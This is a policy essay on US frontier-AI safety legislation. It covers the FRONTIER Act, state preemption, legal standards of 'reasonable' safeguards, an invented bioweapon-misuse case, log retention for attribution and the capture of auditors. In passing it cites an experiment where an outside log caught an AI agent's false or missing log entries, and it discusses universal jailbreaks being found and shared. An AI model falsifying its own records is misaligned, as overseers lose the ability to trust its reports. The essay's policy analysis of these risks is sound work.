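Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to be able to slow down or stop their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Developers would also have to preserve forensic records after an incident. That would prevent a provider from deleting the logs investigators need, but it wouldn't help if the provider had never kept them.

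### The dispute over state laws

Federal lawmakers often pair new rules with a ban on state ones, known as preemption. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal so far on the safety of leading models, but judged that preemption would make it do more harm than good.

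The FRONTIER Act, their revised bill, has a narrower ban, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Obernolte argues that companies need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. The Senate negotiators have discussed a similar trade, in which states would lose the power to enforce some of their own laws on AI risk.

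In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The group and its allies want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, as the AI LEAD Act does. States have so far acted faster than Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were increasingly regulating AI despite a warning from Trump six months earlier. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

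On safeguards, California and New York would lose little if the FRONTIER Act replaced their current laws, because neither law requires a particular level of safety and the federal bill at least tries to. The greater loss would be the power to pass stricter laws later, though the bill doesn't make clear how much of that power states would lose. It preserves laws that apply to everyone, so negligence suits could continue. Its list of subjects that states may not regulate doesn't mention bans on releasing dangerous models. If a state revived New York's original "unreasonable risk" rule, it could argue that the rule doesn't concern transparency, audits or reporting, and a court would have to decide whether the federal law overrides it anyway.

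## How could a regulator set a standard of reasonableness for AI safeguards?

A legislature that wants safeguards to be "reasonable" has to choose who decides what "reasonable" means and who loses when the evidence is unclear. It could leave the question to courts, list the measures it requires, or limit the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It could also require developers to get a safety case approved, or give legal protection, called a safe harbour, to developers that meet a recognised standard.

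| Design | Who has to prove what | Main evidence | How the standard changes | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | The victim proves that the company was careless | What the company knew and did, and what its competitors did | Courts develop it case by case | Settle before a ruling; avoid investigating risks |
| Required measures | The regulator proves that a measure is missing | Inspections | The regulator rewrites the list | Install a weak version of each measure |
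| Limit on remaining risk | The developer shows that the risk is below the limit | Capability tests, red teaming, and estimates of attacks and damage | New tests change the estimate | Choose optimistic inputs |
| Safety case | The developer persuades a regulator or auditor | The same tests and estimates, plus an argument linking them to a safety claim | The developer revises the case as models and threats change | Hide weak assumptions in a long document; choose a lenient auditor |
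| Safe harbour | The developer proves that it met the standard | A certificate or audit | The standards body revises it | Lobby for an easy standard and do no more than it asks |

SB 1047 used an open standard, and Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main liability rule, combined with regulation before release. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis's model state bill for the Future of Life Institute, would give courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model is defective. These include how well its safeguards resist foreseeable jailbreaks, whether the developer limits and monitors use, and how independent its testers were.

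Senator Cantwell's framework is closest to a list of required measures. According to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST's standards would be "measurable", and no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. The EU's code and the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act both base their standard on the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

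Clymer and colleagues worked out what a safety case for misuse could look like. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that better catalogues of AI risks have made it easier to adapt the safety-case method from nuclear power.

The clearest proposal for an AI safe harbour was an early version of California's SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. The official summary of the version that Newsom signed in September 2026 doesn't mention this presumption.

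### One model, five verdicts

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. All the figures here are invented.

- A successful attack would kill several hundred people and do $10 billion in damage.
- With safeguards on, the model adds 0.3% to the yearly chance of an attack, but experts' estimates range from 0.03% to 3%. The added expected damage is therefore $30 million a year, with a range of $3 million to $300 million.
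- The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans. Three outside experts needed 25, 40 and 60 hours to find a universal jailbreak.
- Five million people use the model, and the developer knows only their email addresses.
- Verifying the identity of users who ask advanced biology questions would cost $12 million a year, including the burden on legitimate users, and remove two-thirds of the added risk.

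| Design | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Open standard | No ruling before an attack; afterwards, a jury could well find the developer careless | Which probability the jury believes |
| Required measures | The developer may release the model, unless the list includes identity checks | The wording of the list |
| Limit of $50 million a year in added damage | The developer may release it on the central estimate but not on the highest | Which estimate the rule uses |
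| Safety case | The regulator probably refuses until the developer adds identity checks | Whether bans work against unverified users |
| Safe harbour | The developer may release it and has some protection in court, unless the standard includes identity checks | The wording of the standard |

Under the open standard, the parties would argue about the missing identity checks. The Hand formula requires the checks on the central estimate, where they prevent $20 million in expected damage for $12 million, but not on the lowest estimate, where they prevent only $2 million. The checks are worth their cost if the model adds more than about a one in 560 chance of an attack each year, and nobody can measure the chance that precisely. The victim would still have to persuade the jury that the true chance is above that threshold.

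A list of required measures is quick to apply because it avoids this calculation. But if the list only requires developers to "use classifiers", a classifier that withstands attacks for ten minutes meets the standard as fully as one that withstands them for 40 hours. The regulator could add a performance test, such as requiring that three outside experts each fail to find a universal jailbreak in 20 hours, and the developer in this example would pass it.

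The limit on remaining risk is the most sensitive to how the legislature writes it, and the same evidence can produce a clear failure, a borderline result or an easy pass. The British guideline for accidents that kill 50 or more people allows a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. This model's risk exceeds that even on the lowest estimate. But the model would pass the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risk even on the highest estimate if it brought $1 billion a year in benefits.

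A regulator reading a safety case can ask about things that a list or a single number leaves out. Here it would probably ask how long a banned user needs to get back in. The user needs only a new email address, which takes a few minutes, so bans add almost no delay. The regulator would also point out that the 40 hours apply only to the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person posts it online, any of the other five million users can copy it until the developer notices and fixes the flaw.

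The developer could reply with evidence of fast repairs or limit advanced biology to verified users. The main strength of a safety case is that the regulator can find the weakest part of the argument and ask the developer to fix it before release. The drawback is that another regulator might approve the same document.

Under the safe harbour in the early version of SB 813, the victims could still sue, and the missing identity checks would be their best evidence. But the court would presume that the developer had been careful, which would make their case harder to win. The developer would also have less reason to adopt identity checks before the standards body required them.

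The facts are the same under every design, but the estimates of risk differ by a factor of 100. With so much uncertainty, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. For catastrophic risks, the developer should bear that burden before release, because it has most of the evidence and victims who die can't be compensated.

### The same case for attribution

Now suppose someone carries out the attack four months after last using the model. No classifier flagged the conversations, so the developer deleted them after 30 days. Investigators can trace the account only to an email address.

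An open standard does little about this. Victims can argue that a careful company would have kept better records, but negligence law also requires them to show that the failure to keep them caused their injuries. Better records would have helped the police after the attack, but it would be hard to prove that they would have prevented it. Tsalidis's model bill partly addresses this problem. It would require developers to keep logs and test results for six years, and if a developer couldn't produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against the developer.

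A list of requirements gives a clear answer. If it requires developers to keep such conversations for a year, this developer has broken it. A safe harbour gives almost no answer yet, because developers have no established standard to meet for tracing agents. NIST is still planning its demonstration project on agent identity.

The limit on remaining risk works better for attribution than for safeguards, because a regulator can test attribution safely but can't stage attacks with a biological weapon to test safeguards. It could open 100 accounts, have agents on them read planted codes, and ask the developer to find the sessions. The developer might find 95 of them in the first month and none after four months, and the sessions it found would lead to an email address instead of a person. The regulator could repeat the test every year and publish the results.

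A safety case for attribution could use the same tests. The developer would also have to explain where its traces end, for example at a reseller that keeps no records, and how often that happens.

### What a regulator could measure

The evidence in earlier sections suggests starting figures for an attribution rule. A regulator should treat these figures as proposals to test, since nobody has yet tried them together.

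| Measure | Possible requirement | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| How long logs last | 12 months for conversations on restricted subjects, two years if flagged, 30 days for the rest | The 2026 incidents took up to about seven months to discover |
| Protection from tampering | A second log that the agent can't reach | In the experiment Zhao cites, an outside log caught all 28 false or missing entries |
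| Speed of reply to a lawful request | 24 hours if lives are at risk, otherwise 72 hours | The FRONTIER Act's deadlines for reporting incidents |
| False matches | At most 0.1 expected per search before anyone learns a user's name | At that level, about 90% of matches are right |
| Identity checks | Before access to restricted biology or hacking abilities, and after repeated flags | Anthropic and OpenAI already vet users for restricted access |
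| Success in test traces | A published yearly rate, with a minimum once regulators have a baseline | Chocron and colleagues' tests with planted signals |

**Logs.** A general 30-day limit would have been too short for most of the 2026 incidents. Twelve months would have covered every case.

Keeping every conversation for a year would expose millions of people to the risk of leaks in order to catch very few attackers. The table therefore limits year-long retention to conversations about restricted subjects, which the developer's classifiers are already meant to identify. The classifiers will make mistakes, so the developer will delete some harmful conversations after 30 days and keep some harmless ones for a year.

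Records about the developer's own conduct raise fewer privacy concerns and can be kept longer. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to keep each full audit report for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years. Tsalidis's six-year rule suits test results, but it also covers logs of the model's behaviour, which may contain private conversations.

The limit on false matches applies to the whole search, because false matches add up as the provider searches more sessions. A provider that searches 10,000 sessions would need a false-match rate of no more than one in 100,000 sessions.

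Under the strictest setting that Chocron and colleagues report for planted properties, only 50 conversations would be enough to reach the limit, so an investigator would usually need a second kind of evidence. Even a 90% chance that a match is right is too low to convict someone, so the limit should be used only to decide when an investigator may ask for a name.

A developer should verify users' identities before giving them the capabilities for which tracing matters most. Of the five million users in the invented case, only those who asked for advanced biology or whose accounts repeatedly triggered the classifiers would have to show a passport. Most anonymous use could continue, but an employee investigating fraud at a laboratory might have to choose between anonymity and a useful answer.

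### What depends on other people

A developer can fairly be held responsible only for its own part of a trace, which is to keep logs, search them correctly, reply on time and check documents with reasonable care. It can't make a victim preserve server records, and it can't stop a criminal from buying someone else's identity. A rule that required it to name the right person every time would punish it for other people's failures and encourage it to collect far more personal data than it needs.

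Under a better rule, a court would send the developer a planted code and a ten-minute period, and the developer would have to return the matching account by a deadline. If the account belongs to a reseller, the duty would pass to the reseller, and the developer must already have required the reseller to keep records. A tracing duty doesn't work for open-weight models on private hardware, so the law has to address that loss of traceability when the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

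With safeguards, a developer likewise controls how long its classifiers resist attack, how fast it fixes a jailbreak and how easily a banned user returns, but not the number of would-be attackers or the abilities of competitors' open-weight models, although both affect the expected harm. The government can better estimate the number of attackers because it has intelligence that companies lack. It could publish one figure for every developer to use, which would also stop companies from choosing a convenient one.

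This division doesn't excuse a developer whose safeguards were weak. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate.

### Can an auditor answer the question?

A regulator with few experts may want outside auditors to examine the evidence. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes laws on such audits that three states passed in 2026. Illinois requires yearly outside audits of leading developers. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how to license auditors. California requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

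An audit can check whether a developer followed its plan, or whether the plan was good enough. California's new laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Under SB 53, an auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company fully complied, even if its plan allowed safeguards that can be jailbroken in ten minutes. An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a state commission would have written minimum compliance standards and also "advanced safety standards" for systems that went substantially beyond the minimum.

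The FRONTIER Act provides for both kinds of audit, but only its licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer had done enough. A verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

But the verifier can't block a release. The bill penalizes a developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report, but it doesn't expressly penalize one that answers the report without fixing the problem. The under secretary could write rules that make corrections mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model. In the invented case, a verifier might consider the missing identity checks a serious weakness but not an imminent catastrophic risk, so the five million users could keep their access.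 Under Cantwell's framework, the model would have to pass its audit before those users could get access.

Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. This risk is greater than usual in AI because a verifier would have so few potential customers that losing one could ruin it. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the client from making payment depend on the result. Verifiers have to disclose their funding, and they send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to negotiate over the wording.

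The bill weakens another incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the job. But a verifier that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing, so the main penalty it faced would be losing its licence.

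Supporters also rely on auditors' concern for their reputation. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's fraudulent accounts. The example also shows the limits of reputation, because Enron's investors had already lost their money by the time Andersen collapsed.

The government could reduce capture by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a fee on the industry. It should also repeat some of their tests. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. An agency like AISI could run the tests itself.

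Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A red team's full record would show the jailbreaks the team found and the attempts it abandoned, both of which could be missing from a summary written shortly before the audit.

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Critics may be suspicious of this support, since a company can back a rule because it is easy to satisfy as well as because it is sensible. The test of the requirement is whether a verifier that finds a serious weakness can make the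 company fix it.

### Stale lists, missing numbers and low customs

Fixed lists of safeguards go out of date quickly, as their critics say. AISI's automated jailbreaks already threaten any rule measured in hours of expert effort. The 2026 proposals respond with regular updates. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary review the minimum requirements at least once a year, and a verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. Yearly updates are still slow compared with the pace of a developer that releases several models in six months. A list should therefore contain only cheap, proven precautions that are unlikely to prove a mistake later, such as classifiers for biology, limits on access and testing by an outside red team.

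Lists can also encourage empty compliance, because a company that has completed every item might stop looking for weaknesses the list missed. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which let serious safety problems persist despite formal procedures.

Risk limits have the opposite problem, because they require estimates that nobody can check against experience. Leaving out the number doesn't help, since a jury applying the Hand formula needs the same probability and may guess it without writing it down. A written estimate at least lets critics see which assumption matters. The sensible response is to require a range of estimates and base the decision on the highest, unless the developer can show why it is implausible. This would block some safe models. The developer in the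 invented case would need more than identity checks to meet the $50 million limit, because those checks would lower its highest estimate only from $300 million to $100 million.

If reasonableness depended on industry custom, a few companies could keep the standard low by agreeing, even tacitly, to do very little. Courts can already reject a careless custom, as they did in *The T.J. Hooper*, and Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's risk framework can carry weight in negligence cases even when most companies ignore them. Under Tsalidis's bill, neither following the state of the art nor complying with a regulation would by itself defeat a claim. In its September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation went further and asked for mandatory, independent audits in addition to government-set standards.

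A safe harbour works against those protections if the industry writes the standard. Its one advantage is that it rewards a company for letting outsiders inspect it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and compensation funds that pay victims without deciding who was at fault. Immunity could reduce a company's incentive to avoid finding risks, and a fund could pay the victims who lose their right to sue.

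The US nuclear industry has a version of this trade. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues suggest using such a cap to persuade AI developers to seek certification, but note that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm. A government that adopted one would have to commit to covering damages above the cap or leave victims without payment for them.

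A legislature can combine the designs so that each covers another's weakness. It could require a short list of precautions from every developer of a dangerous model, and an approved safety case from those whose models give novices real help with a mass-casualty weapon. Negligence law would still apply to anything the regulator missed. Courts could treat certification as evidence of care without presuming that a certified developer was careful, because the standards are too new for courts to trust them that much.

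### Would strict rules protect the largest companies?

A $5 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 10% for a company with $50 million. Large companies can also afford staff to deal with regulators, so strict rules could keep out competitors that might have built safer models.

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Every developer of a model above the computing threshold has to publish a report on its risks. Yearly audits begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and only the largest developers need a verifier. This protects small companies, but a small developer's model can kill as many people as a large one's. The under secretary can raise the thresholds as computing becomes cheaper but can't lower them, so a company that learns to build dangerous models on a small budget would stay outside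 the stricter rules.

Xinhua reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. These would apply to the small developer as soon as tests showed that its model was dangerous. Someone would also have to test models below the size thresholds, and the government could pay for this so that the smallest companies didn't have to.

Different rules in each state would add to the burden. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state laws costly and self-defeating and wants a federal law that overrides them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar complaint about California's audit laws. States could meet much of this objection by accepting one another's audits, so that a developer paid for one instead of several, and they could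 still require stronger safeguards than Congress does.
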